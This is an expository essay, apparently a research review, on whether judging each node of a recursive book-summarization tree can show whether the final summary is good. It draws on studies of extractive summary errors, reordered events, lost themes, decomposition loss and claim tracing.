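A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it comes word for word from the source. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, tested 16 systems that summarize a news article by copying sentences or parts of sentences from it in their original order. People checked the systems' summaries of 100 articles, 1,600 summaries in all, and found at least one problem in 30.3% of them.

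One of the articles is about Mount Everest. It begins by saying that most climbers fail to reach the top, but that they do leave their trash. "That's why", it continues, an Indian army team plans to climb the mountain and collect waste. One system copied the sentence about failed climbs and the sentence about the army team but left out the statement about trash between them, so in its summary the team goes up because most climbers fail. Another system combined fragments from different sentences so that more than 200 climbers seemed to have died "to clean up the trash", when they had died trying to reach the summit.

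Zhang and colleagues sorted the problems into five types, and a summary could have more than one:

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "she" or "that" points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Such a word is ambiguous or points to nothing | 15.4% |
| A linking word or fragment connects to the wrong thing | 1.1% |
| A linking word or fragment has nothing to connect to | 10.7% |
| The summary misleads in some other way, for example through one-sided selection | 4.9% |

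By their definitions, only wrong references and wrong connections make a summary fail the test of entailment, and together they affect at most 5% of the summaries. At least a quarter of the summaries therefore had a problem even though the article entailed what they contained. A judge who tested only entailment would have passed all of these summaries. The project's judges also assessed coherence, and would probably have failed some of them for their dangling words. Checking coherence helps less when a bad link reads smoothly, as in the first Everest summary.

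Choosing more important content didn't solve the problem. The two systems that picked text for its overlap with a human-written summary had the most problems. The simplest system, which copied the first three sentences of the article and so kept the links between them, had the fewest.

These percentages don't carry over directly to the book project, because the study used single-step summaries of news, and the book project's model wrote its own sentences and could repair a broken link. But a tree gives a broken link more chances to cause errors. Suppose the first Everest summary were a leaf summary. Its judge has the article and can see that the trash is missing. The next judge has only the summary, which makes the failed climbs look like the reason for the team's trip. A higher summary that began "Because most climbers fail, the Indian army is sending a team" would match its input but misstate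 the article.

### True statements in the wrong order

Changing the order of events can be just as misleading. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, who leaves her violent partner Mike and later goes out with John. If an account includes only events that happened but puts the outing first, Mike's violence looks like a reaction to it, and Amy seems partly to blame.

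Zheng and colleagues built the MontageLie test to find out whether automated checkers detect this. They began with 1,303 correct summaries, 666 of television episodes and 637 of literary texts. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, divided each summary into events in chronological order. A program then shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new account by adding them one at a time, with instructions to treat each as the next thing that happened.

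They made four reordered versions of every summary and measured the shuffling by the share of event pairs in the wrong order. In the version that was easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of the pairs were reversed, so the story ran nearly backward. In the hardest, only 5% to 15% were reversed, or three to six of the 45 pairs in a ten-event summary. Two people checked a sample of 50 cases and found that, at every level of shuffling, the events were intact in at least 98% of the reordered summaries and the meaning had changed in at least 96%.

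Each checker received the original transcript or literary text, which averaged about 4,200 words, and scored how well a summary matched it. Zheng and colleagues reported how often a checker scored a correct summary higher than a reordered one, counting ties as half. A perfect checker would get 100, and guessing would get 50.

| Checker | What it examines | Easiest version | Hardest version | Average |
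|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore, using GPT-4o mini | Each small fact separately | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole account | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | Each small fact, plus the order of events | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FactScore did no better than guessing because it checks each fact separately. "Amy went out with John" and "Mike hit Amy" are both true, so even a skilled checker would miss that an account had put them in the wrong order. The same model did much better when it read the whole account, but still made many mistakes. DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own method, checks the facts and then compares their order in the account with their order in the source. It scored almost 15 points higher than FactScore, but only one point higher than giving the model the whole account.

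Unlike FactScore, the judges in the book project were people who each read a whole summary against its whole input, so the whole-account result is the closer comparison. Even so, that result is little evidence of how a careful person, or a model much stronger than GPT-4o mini, would do. The reordered accounts were also all machine-written, and Zheng and colleagues warn that they may differ in style from misleading accounts that people write. The result for separate facts applies more generally, because even a better model can't see an order that it isn't shown. Checking one claim at a time would make a judge's task easier, but would remove the information needed to catch this kind of error.

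In another respect, the checkers had an advantage over most judges in a tree because they could consult the original source. Suppose a novel opens with Amy going out with John, and a much later chapter returns to the time when she lived with Mike. The chapter's first page gives the year, but Mike hits Amy several pages later, in a different leaf. That leaf's summary accurately reads "Mike hits Amy." Summaries are combined in page order, so a higher one becomes "Amy goes out with John, and Mike hits her." The judge there finds both events in the input, in the same order. At the root, the sentence becomes "Mike attacks Amy because she is seeing John." A strict judge would reject "because", since the input gives no motive. A judge who allowed reasonable interpretation would probably accept it. Neither could tell from the input that the attack came first.

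## Why no single judge can tell what matters to the whole book

A reader can trace a false statement in the final summary down the tree, but an omission leaves no sentence to trace.

A careful judge can assess coverage by ranking the contents of one input by importance and checking that the summary kept the most important ones. But how much a detail matters to the book depends on all the other pages, and the judge hasn't seen most of them.

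### Clues that look unimportant

Wu and colleagues gave mystery novels as an example, because an early detail may not prove important until much later. More careful judging can't solve this, as an invented case shows.

Suppose two novels are identical until the last chapter. In chapter 3 of both, a gardener remarks that the hall clock runs an hour fast, and the heroine's brother comes home from abroad. The leaf summary has room for only one of these facts, and the model keeps the brother's return. In the last chapter of one novel, the clock's error disproves the murderer's alibi. In the other, the clock never comes up again and the brother inherits the house.

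The leaf judge has the same passage, previous context and summary in both cases, so it has to give the same verdict. Passing the summary is wrong for the novel with the alibi, and failing it is wrong for the other novel. No rule for judging that leaf can be right about both books, so the strong reading of the premise is false for coverage.

Mystery writers create this situation on purpose. *Detective ToM* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) analyzes crime stories by comparing a reader's state of mind before and after the solution. The solution should surprise the reader but make sense in hindsight. A judge at an early leaf always reads without knowing the solution, and so will pass over a well-hidden clue.

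Telling judges to keep every odd detail would not work either. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) points out that in fiction it is often hard to tell in advance what will matter, and discusses a barometer that appears briefly in a story with no obvious function in the plot. Novels are full of such objects, and a leaf summary that kept them all would have no room for the events.

Losing a clue often does limited damage, because the detective usually explains it at the end. The last leaf summaries then mention the fast clock again, so the root summary can include it. More is lost when the book never explains the connection. If a novel ends with a woman putting on a coat that her mother wore 300 pages earlier, the last leaf summary may report only that she puts on a coat, and the judges above it have no reason to prefer a summary that keeps that detail.

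Nonfiction writers usually tell readers what matters. Wu and colleagues tested their final summaries on 40 books, six of them nonfiction, and the summaries of those six ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. Wu and colleagues did not consider this strong evidence, and nonfiction may be easier to summarize for other reasons, such as having fewer characters to confuse.

### A theme made of small details

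A clue is a single fact that may come up again later in the book. Wu and colleagues also described a harder case, in which many small details imply a buildup of love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, but together they form a prominent theme.

Suppose a novel about two sisters has 200 passages, one for each leaf. In 120 of them, the younger sister shows some sign of resentment, such as a late reply or a forgotten birthday. In each of those passages, seven other details matter more, and each leaf summary has room for only five.

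The leaf summaries keep 1,000 details in total, and none of them is a sign of resentment. Each leaf judge was right to pass its summary, because the summary kept the five most important things in the passage. The judges higher up were right too, since nothing in their inputs suggested resentment as a theme. But someone who had read the novel would say the final summary missed what the book was about.

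The judging rules make this outcome more likely because they penalize unimportant details. A leaf summary that replaced its fifth detail with the forgotten birthday would get a worse verdict, and training on such verdicts would teach the model to leave birthdays out.

Slightly longer leaf summaries could change the result. If each leaf kept eight details, a height-1 node with ten leaves below it would receive about six signs of resentment among its 80 details. The judge there could see a pattern and expect the summary to name it. A leaf judge can't know that three more details per leaf would have saved the theme.

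In a real novel the signs' ranks would vary, and a few would get through. Suppose one in 20 makes the top five. Six signs then reach height 1, scattered over 20 nodes, so most would be the only sign among about 50 other details. A height-1 summary has room for perhaps seven or eight details, and a single late reply is unlikely to be one of them.

Something similar seems to have happened with *Transcendent Kingdom*, the novel in which the model gave Gifty a second dead brother. According to the human-written summary, Gifty studies how mice regulate reward-seeking, and privately hopes to understand the addiction that killed her brother and the depression that followed for her mother. In the model's summary, she is a doctoral student in neuroscience and her brother died of an overdose, but the two facts aren't connected. The summary does include Raymond, who leaves her after six months of dating.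 Readers of the book gave it 3 out of 7 for coverage. Wu and colleagues don't print the lower nodes, so the connection may have been lost at any level of the tree.

### A Promised Land without the presidency

The judges in the book project also reported that a summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues listed this under the second most serious problem their judges found, that the model often picked out disjointed, unimportant pieces and missed the essence of the story.

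Splitting the book may have contributed to the omission. In most passages about his time in office, the fact that Obama is president is background, so a short leaf summary would cover the decision or crisis at hand instead. But the memoir also covers the election, and any judge whose input included his victory should have failed a summary that left it out. So at least one node's summary was probably bad even for its own input, which makes this case weaker evidence against local judgment than the invented novel about the sisters.

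The same method could also have avoided the omission. The best of six summaries from the model trained with reinforcement learning opens with Obama winning the presidency in 2008, then covers health care, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

The best of nine summaries from the version trained only to imitate people shows the opposite mistake. It mentions that Obama was president, but two sentences are about a woman named Laura, whose breast cancer has spread to her bones. Her illness may well be the most important fact in the passage where she appears, and a leaf judge would want the summary to include it. In a summary of the entire memoir, it takes up space that the human-written summary gives to Obama's family and campaigns.

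### When every part is right and the whole is wrong

The loss in the sisters' novel is decomposition loss, meaning quality lost because someone split the task, even though every node did its own job perfectly. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give a formula that separates it from other losses. In their setup, worker models each handle one chunk of a long text, and a manager model merges the results. They define fidelity as a fraction, where 1 means that nothing is lost, and write:

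*Total fidelity = task fidelity × aggregator fidelity × model fidelity*

Task fidelity falls when the right answer depends on connections between chunks. Aggregator fidelity falls when the manager merges the partial results badly. Model fidelity falls when the workers make mistakes on their own chunks.

In a summarization tree, the leaves are the workers and the nodes above them merge the results. Judging each node can catch mistakes in both the workers' output and the merging, so at best it raises the last two factors to 1. Suppose task fidelity is 0.7 and the other two factors are 0.9 each. Total fidelity is then about 0.57. Making every node perfect raises it only to 0.7, because judging individual nodes doesn't affect task fidelity.

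When all three losses are small, they roughly add up. Losses of 5%, 3% and 2% make a total loss of 9.7%, close to their sum of 10%. But Xu and colleagues could not measure the three factors directly and had to infer their effects from how scores changed with chunk size.

One of their tasks shows decomposition loss in its simplest form. A model has to find a number by rank, such as the second smallest, in a list too long to handle at once. With six numbers, for example, one worker might get {1, 9, 10} and another {2, 3, 8}. If each reports the second smallest number in its set, they correctly answer 9 and 3, but the second smallest of all six numbers is 2. The manager can't recover the 2 because neither worker reported it.

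The solution is to ask each worker for its two smallest numbers. The manager then receives 1, 9, 2 and 3, and correctly answers 2. This always works because a number that is one of the two smallest in the full list has at most one smaller number in its own set, so its worker will report it. The same reasoning applies at every level of the tree, so a tree in which each node passes up its two smallest numbers gives the right answer for a list of any length.

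Xu and colleagues had a language model, the "planner", write the workers' instructions, and it produced this solution by itself. For summarizing a book, the planner told each worker to write a concise summary "highlighting key points and themes" of its excerpt. Each worker must still decide what is important in one excerpt.

A distinction from database research explains why books are harder. *Data Cube*, a paper on computing totals and other summaries of large tables, calls a calculation algebraic if a fixed-size result from each part is enough to compute the answer for the whole. Finding the *N* largest values is one example. It calls a calculation holistic if no fixed size is enough, as with the median or the most frequent value.

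Suppose three parts of a list contain these letters:

| Part | Most frequent letter | Second most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 5 times | R, 4 times |
| 2 | B, 5 times | R, 4 times |
| 3 | C, 5 times | R, 4 times |

R is the most frequent letter overall, appearing 12 times, but it disappears if each part reports only its most frequent letter. Reporting the top two would keep R here, but for any fixed number of letters reported, one can construct a longer list whose most frequent letter falls just below the cutoff in every part.

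The sisters' resentment is like R but harder to count, because a late reply and a forgotten birthday are different events, and only someone who already suspects the theme would group them.

### What splitting gained and lost in experiments

Decomposition loss has to be weighed against the mistakes a model makes when it reads everything at once. Xu and colleagues' simplest task was to look up a value in a long list. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, was right every time with lists of up to 32,000 tokens, but only 15% of the time at 128,000 tokens. When the researchers split the longest lists into chunks, its accuracy was between 91% and 100%.

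They also tested summarization and a task in which the model reads a dialogue script with one character's name hidden and must identify the character. The texts were again 128,000 tokens long. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and the character task by accuracy.

| Task and model | One pass | 1,000-token chunks | Best chunk size |
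|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, GPT-4o mini | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 (4,000 or 16,000 tokens) |
| Summarization, Llama 70B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 (8,000 tokens) |
| Hidden character, GPT-4o mini | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.18 (32,000 tokens) |
| Hidden character, Llama 70B | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 (64,000 tokens) |

Splitting helped with summarization only at some chunk sizes. GPT-4o mini beat its one-pass score with chunks of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but not with smaller or larger ones. Llama beat its one-pass score with chunks of 4,000 tokens or more. Both models did worse than in one pass with chunks of 1,000 tokens, and the leaves in the book project were even smaller, at about 600 tokens. The comparison with the book project is only approximate, because Xu and colleagues merged all the chunks in one step instead of building a tree.

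Splitting the script lowered accuracy at identifying the hidden character at every chunk size. Readers identify a character from how others talk to them throughout the script, so the evidence is spread out, like the evidence for a theme. Overlapping neighboring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference to Llama's accuracy on this task, which suggests that the problem was not a few clues cut in half at the boundaries.

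The gain on summarization is hard to interpret because shared words are a poor measure of coverage. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, illustrate this with an invented debate between three people about spending money on doughnuts. A faithful summary scored 0.86 on a version of ROUGE that counts shared pairs of neighboring words. A summary that left out one speaker still scored 0.69, while a legitimate paraphrase scored 0.07. Llama's increase from 0.19 to 0.28 could therefore mean that its summaries included more of what mattered, or only that their wording was closer to the reference.

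Whether splitting helps more than it hurts also depends on the model. Splitting helps most when a model gets confused by long inputs, and newer models handle these better than GPT-4o mini did. The loss from separating connected passages would remain even if every node were perfect.

### How much detail survives

Themes like the sisters' resentment depend on small details, which summaries lose first. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, measured this with 16 novels averaging 101,000 tokens. They divided each novel into passages of 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o list the facts in each passage at three levels of detail. Six models from 2024 then read each entire novel and wrote summaries in answer to questions, each about one passage. Deng and colleagues counted how many of the listed facts appeared in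 the answers.

| Level of detail within the passage | Facts about meaning and ideas | Facts about events |
|---|---|---|
| Central theme | 76–90% | 77–95% |
| Supporting points | 43–54% | 43–64% |
| Specific details | 11–27% | 15–38% |

The ranges run from the weakest model to the strongest. Models included specific details from the middle of the book even less often, at a rate up to 10 percentage points lower than for details from the beginning or end. Longer answers did not include noticeably more of the facts.

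These models had the full text and a question that told them what to look for. Nodes in a summarization tree have neither, and a detail has to be selected four times to reach the root. The figures don't measure what a tree loses, but they suggest that few details would reach the root.

*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) examines how much more a summary preserves when it is allowed more words. Models summarized passages of about 5,000 tokens at increasing lengths, and the study measured how many questions about the passage another model could answer from the summary alone. Below about 300 words, some small models did about as well as larger ones. Above 500 words, the small models struggled to use the extra words, and some longer summaries led to more wrong answers.

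The longest summaries in the book project were 384 tokens, or just under 300 words. If Gong and colleagues' result applies there, lack of space limits coverage at these lengths more than model size does, so a larger model in the same tree might not preserve much more.

Both studies also base importance on small pieces of text. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the significance of each fact from the 4,000-token passage containing it. Gong and colleagues built their questions by merging outlines of segments of at most 200 words. If no single passage made the sisters' resentment look important, it might not appear among the facts or questions, and a summary that omitted it could still get a perfect score.

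### Who is left out

A summary of a debate or public consultation may leave out some people's views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions about ten social questions and found that the models' summaries tended to under-represent minority positions.

A tree could make this worse. Suppose 150 of 3,000 people hold a certain view, and each leaf summarizes a random batch of ten opinions. About 60% of the batches will not contain the view, about 31% will contain it once, and only about 9% will contain it more than once. A judge could reasonably pass a summary that leaves out one opinion in ten, so the view might vanish from most of the tree even though 150 people hold it.

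Yet a tree can also keep people in the summary whom a single pass would leave out. Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. To see how well a summary represented each speaker, they had another model extract everything the summary attributed to that person, and compared it with the original speech. When the models summarized a debate in one pass, most of them represented speakers in the middle of the debate less faithfully, and two smaller models often omitted these speakers entirely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this pattern.

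Summarizing each speech separately before merging reduced the problem in all five models, especially with an extra level in between. But in three of the models, the extra level made the summary less faithful to the earliest speakers' contributions.

The design of this tree helps explain why it worked. Each leaf was one complete speech, and the model filled in a form with the speaker's issue, position, arguments and proposals, plus a few quotations. Cunningham and colleagues knew in advance that every speaker mattered and what a reader would want to know about each one, so their task was more like finding the two smallest numbers than finding the theme of a novel. They also cite an earlier study in which summarizing in levels improved summaries of scientific papers, which have a standard structure, but worsened summaries of every other kind of text.

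Even with this design, the summaries represented speakers of languages with less text online less faithfully, including when the models worked from official English translations. Those translations may have lost information, and the method of comparison was less reliable for these languages. Most of the models also included more of what speakers from left-of-center parties had said. For one of the small models, this party gap showed only when it summarized in levels, because in a single pass it left out too many speakers from every party for the gap to be visible.

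A judge who compared one speech with its summary would be unlikely to notice the party gap. Leaving out one of a conservative speaker's arguments is a reasonable way to shorten a speech. The bias appears only when someone compares many speeches and finds that the models shortened one side's more than the other's.

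## Comparing scores for nodes with scores from people who read the book

Invented novels can refute only the strong reading of the premise. Testing the weak reading requires two sets of scores, one from judges who see only a node's input and one from people who have read the book. Wu and colleagues collected both for their 2021 paper, which is the main direct evidence.

### How readers rated the summaries

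"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, none of which were in GPT-3's training data. Two judges read each book and wrote their own summaries. Each judge then rated the models' summaries and the other judge's summary from 1 to 7.

The models' summaries came from two sizes of GPT-3, with 175 billion and 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Wu and colleagues trained three versions of each size. One learned to imitate human summaries of nodes from the whole tree. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning, one on nodes from the whole tree and one on only the first subtree (each book's first height-1 node and the leaves beneath it). Each version summarized every book three times, splitting the text into chunks at different places each time.

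Readers gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a 6, and more than 15% a 5. According to OpenAI, the average human-written summary received about a 6. The average model summary scored far lower.

The two readers of a book agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better, which limits how well any judgments of individual nodes could match theirs. If the readers' mistakes were independent, even a judge who always knew the better summary would agree with a given reader only about 89% of the time.

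Current models are far stronger than GPT-3, so these scores are a poor guide to how good a book summary would be today. The relation between node scores and book scores is probably less outdated, because it depends partly on what each judge can see.

### Where node scores pointed the right way

The clearest success of node ratings was predicting which of two models readers would find worse. The last 175-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained on the whole tree got worse ratings on individual nodes than the one before it. The difference convinced them to commit to the earlier model for their other results before any reader had rated a book summary. Readers then also found the last model noticeably worse. This was an easy case, though, because the model had become worse at every height of the tree.

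The best model trained on the whole tree and the best one trained on the first subtree were harder to compare. The whole-tree model did worse on lower nodes and better on higher ones, and readers rated the two models' book summaries about equally. The first-subtree model would have scored higher on an average over all nodes, because most nodes are leaves, but lower if only the top of the tree were counted. Ranking two such models by node scores requires deciding how much each height should count.

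Wu and colleagues also compared temperatures, which control how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. They report that the best temperatures for leaves were also the best for whole books, but the evidence for this is weak. For the small imitation model, 0.6 was best on both tasks. For the large one, about 0.3 was best on leaves, but all three settings they tried did about equally well on whole books.

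A broader result also supports the weak reading. At the larger model size, people who had read the books rated summaries by the models trained with reinforcement learning on local judgments significantly higher than summaries by the imitation model. The improvement was smaller at the smaller size. The reinforcement learning models had more training data, so the comparison doesn't show that their method was better. But the extra data consisted of judgments of single nodes, and adding it improved summaries of whole books.

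### What training on one corner of the tree shows

The first-subtree models summarized whole books about as well as the whole-tree models, even though they were trained only on the opening of each book and never on nodes above height 1.

Two automatic tests gave similar results. On BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, the large first-subtree model scored 43.2 for words shared with the references and the whole-tree model scored 41.5, though the whole-tree model scored slightly higher for similarity of meaning. On NarrativeQA, another AI model answered questions about a story using only the summaries, and its answers were slightly better on all four measures when it used the first-subtree model's summaries.

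Training on judgments from a small part of the tree improved the rest of it, which is good news for anyone who wants to supervise with fewer human judgments. It is less encouraging that training on judgments near the top didn't help. Those nodes are closest to the final summary, so training on judgments of them should have helped if those judgments were a good guide to its quality.

Wu and colleagues suggest several reasons why it didn't. They had tuned the large models very little because of the cost. Only about a third of the tasks in whole-tree training were leaves, although leaves make up most of a real tree. Judgments at higher nodes were also noisier, because the input summaries got worse toward the top. Judges agreed with each other less often when they rated the input summaries as less coherent.

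That last finding counts against local judgment in practice, because the judge at the root may have the most confusing input in the tree, and no later judge can catch mistakes made there.

### Why good rankings can come with inflated scores

Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than summaries on any of the individual node tasks. This is the strongest evidence against judging a whole summary by its node scores, since someone who saw only those scores would have expected much better book summaries.

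Part of the drop could come from how people use the scale. A 5 for a summary of a two-page passage may not mean the same as a 5 for a summary of a novel, especially to someone who has just read the novel. But the same readers gave the human-written summaries about a 6 on average, so they were willing to give high scores to short summaries of long books.

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulate at each level. This could inflate node scores without changing the ranking of models. Suppose one model preserves 95% of the quality of its input at every step and another preserves 90%. After four steps, the first has 81% left and the second 66%. The node scores would rank the models correctly but overstate the quality of both final summaries. They would also understate the difference between the models, which grows from 5 points to more than 15.

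The order can change if the models differ in a way that no node score measures. Suppose a third model preserves 94% at each step, which leaves 78% after four steps. Its node scores are slightly lower than the first model's. But suppose the first model also drops the small recurring details that make up a theme, as in the novel about the two sisters, and this reduces its remaining quality by a tenth. It ends with 73%, and readers of the book would prefer the third model.

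A large difference in node scores is therefore safer to rely on than a small one. As training improves the node scores of competing models, the differences between them may shrink, while the losses that node scores miss stay the same. Node scores may then become less useful for telling which model writes the best book summary.

### Translations judged by the sentence and by the document

Something similar happened in machine translation. An evaluation of single sentences had found no significant difference between a machine system and professional translators on Chinese news articles. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether this result held for entire articles.

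Professional translators compared pairs of English translations, one by a person and one by a machine. Each pair covered either a single sentence or a whole article, and the articles averaged about eight sentences. One group of translators also saw the Chinese text and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. Another group saw only the English and chose the better text. Both groups could declare a tie.

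| Question | Preferred the human translation, single sentences | Preferred the human translation, whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Which expresses the meaning better? | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which is better English? | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

These figures leave out ties. On meaning, the judges had no significant preference when they saw single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translations of whole articles. On the quality of the English, they preferred the human versions in both cases, more strongly for whole articles.

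One article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. A judge who sees only one of those sentences might accept the name, but a reader of the article would think there were three apps. The summary of *Transcendent Kingdom* has a similar mix-up, in which one brother appears as two, Buzz and Nana.

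The experiment was small, with four judges for each question, and they often disagreed. Translation also has only one level, so errors could not build up from step to step. Even so, judging in parts inflated the machine's score and, when judges rated meaning, hid a difference that they could see with the whole article. Läubli and colleagues expected this problem to grow as machine translation improved, because more of the remaining errors would be ones that judges can't detect from a single sentence.

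### Novels scored by the chapter

A test on novels points the other way. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, asked AI models to rate 150 novels that were too recent to be in the models' training data, then compared the results with the books' average ratings on Goodreads. The models judged the novels themselves, not summaries, but the choice between judging parts and judging the whole was similar.

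In one method, a model scored each chapter, with a summary of the earlier plot for context, and a program averaged the scores. In another, the model revised a running score after every chapter. In a third, it scored the book from a plot summary, an analysis of the characters and some excerpts. For books that fit in the models' context windows, Yang and Jin also tried giving a model the full text at once.

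The table shows how well each method's overall scores matched the order of the readers' ratings. A value of 1 would mean the same order, and guessing would give 0.

| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text in one pass (shorter books only) | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Running score, revised after each chapter | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Score from a condensed version | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Average of chapter scores | 0.15 | 0.15 |

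Averaging chapter scores worked best for both models, and reading the whole novel at once was barely better than guessing. But even the best result is weak. Leaving ties aside, a value of 0.15 means the model ordered about 58% of pairs of books the same way as the readers, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

These models did poorly with full texts because they handled long inputs badly. Yang and Jin found that their critiques of long books were often generic. The result doesn't count against judging a book as a whole, since the Goodreads ratings used as the target came from people who read whole novels. A model that handles long texts better might reverse the ranking of the methods.

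They also trained a small model on 176,000 reader reviews of 450 other novels. Although it saw only the condensed version of each book, it reached 0.28, or agreement on about 64% of pairs, almost twice the best result in the table. A judge with limited information can evidently do much better after learning from the judgments of people who had full information. In the book project, by contrast, the reward model learned only from judgments of nodes.

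### The count that nobody has published

Low scores for whole books don't by themselves refute the premise that a book summary is good if every node is good. A bad leaf summary can make the book summary bad, but this doesn't contradict the premise, because that leaf should have failed when judged locally. The accumulated errors that Wu and colleagues describe are largely of this kind. Only decomposition loss, where the book summary is bad even though every node is good, would count against the premise.

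Separating the two requires sorting trees into four groups:

| | Readers find the final summary good | Readers find the final summary bad |
|---|---|---|
| Every node passes | The premise holds | The premise fails |
| At least one node fails | The failure did little harm | The premise is not tested |

Wu and colleagues report average scores but not how many trees fall into each group. They released the book summaries with the readers' ratings, but nobody appears to have published that count, either from those ratings or from a new experiment with human judges. The count would require a judgment of each of the roughly 220 nodes beneath every summary, in addition to the ratings of the final summaries.

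Few trees would be in the top row. If 99% of nodes passed, independently of one another, only about 11% of trees would have no failing node. If 95% passed, only about one tree in 80,000 would have none. In a practical experiment, researchers would have to correct each failing summary before the next node used it, then give the final summary to people who had read the book. Checking the leaves of one tree takes about as long as reading the book, so each tree would take at least twice as long as an ordinary reading.

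### Tracing false claims through the tree

The nearest substitute follows individual claims and uses an AI model to do the checking. It builds on *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), in which people judged claims from AI-written summaries of new books they had read. Models had written those summaries in a tree, but the researchers had not kept all the intermediate summaries.

In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) rebuilt the trees for 22 of the books with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, this time keeping every node. They extracted 734 claims from the final summaries, used the earlier readers' verdicts for nearly half, and labeled the rest by hand. The books did not fully support 14% of the claims, which is four or five in a typical summary.

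They then had GPT-4o check each claim without seeing these labels. It first looked for support in the root's input, then in the inputs of the nodes where it had found support, and so on down to the text of the book. Under the strict rule, a claim failed if it lacked support at any step. Under a more lenient rule, a claim that lacked support at an earlier step could still pass if the book's text supported it. For comparison, they gave two other models the full book and asked them to judge each claim directly.

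| Method | False claims caught | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, every step must support the claim | 86.5% | 17.2% |
| Lenient rule, the text of the book can rescue a claim | 70.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the whole book | 31.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini reads the whole book | 17.7% | 1.3% |

Under the strict rule, about six in seven false claims failed at least one step. The tree contained a visible fault for these claims, so they don't count against the premise. The other 13.5% passed every step, although the book did not support them. This figure is the closest thing to a measurement of the share of errors that every check misses.

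Many of these were probably mistakes by the checker. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed a sample of false claims that GPT-4o had accepted under either rule, they found mostly bad inferences and overlooked details. One claim was that a character named Charlie Brown is eager to reunite with her husband Harry. GPT-4o inferred that they were married from evidence that she was eager to see him, but a strict judge would have rejected the claim.

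The strict rule also rejected so many true claims that they outnumbered the false ones it caught. For example, GPT-4o rejected the true claim that the novel *Weyward* tells the interconnected stories of three women. The evidence for the connection is subtle and scattered through the book, and the checker did not gather enough of it. Checking a claim step by step can thus penalize a summary for naming a theme.

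Metropolitansky and Larson also estimated where the false claims they caught had entered the tree. On average across 13 versions of their method, about 20% came from the leaves, 47% from the nodes between the leaves and the root, and 32% from the root. Each tree had dozens of leaves but only two to six nodes in between, so a single merging step was far more likely than a single leaf to introduce a false claim that reached the final summary. This fits the view in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) that repeated merging can amplify a model's fabrications. It also suggests that checking only the leaves, where judges can see the book, would miss most of the false claims.

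These results support the premise for accuracy, where the proof by induction gives the most reason to expect it to hold. They provide no evidence about coverage, because the method checks only what the final summary includes.

### Errors that whole-summary judges miss

Comparing node scores with readers' scores treats the readers as the standard, but people who have the full source also pass summaries that contain errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of summaries in which people had marked each summary as faithful to its source or not. One false sentence is supposed to make a summary unfaithful, but the researchers suspected that people pass a summary when most of its sentences are right.

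Five AI models judged every sentence separately. Their verdicts were then combined in two ways, by taking the average or by failing a summary if any sentence failed. The average matched the human verdicts more closely for all five models in two of the four collections, and for three of the five models in the other two.

They also looked for summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence or sentences. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful, depending on the collection. A person rechecked 78 of the flagged sentences against the sources and found that 61 were unsupported.

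Most of these summaries were only a few sentences long, and a reader who has to remember an entire novel could easily miss more errors. The book project's readers also gave scores from 1 to 7, which encourages this sort of averaging, so even a 6 doesn't show that every sentence in a summary is true.

Judges of single nodes may also average across sentences. If a judge passes a leaf summary with four true sentences and one false one, which a strict judge would have failed, every node in the tree could pass and the final summary could still be false. Asking for a separate verdict on each sentence would reduce this leniency, but it would miss events told in the wrong order.

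## Combining verdicts from judges who each see one step

When each judge evaluates a single step, someone has to combine the verdicts into one, and the method of combining them can decide the outcome. A tree with 219 excellent summaries and one disastrous one gets a nearly perfect average score, but it fails if every node has to pass.

### Weakest step, product or average

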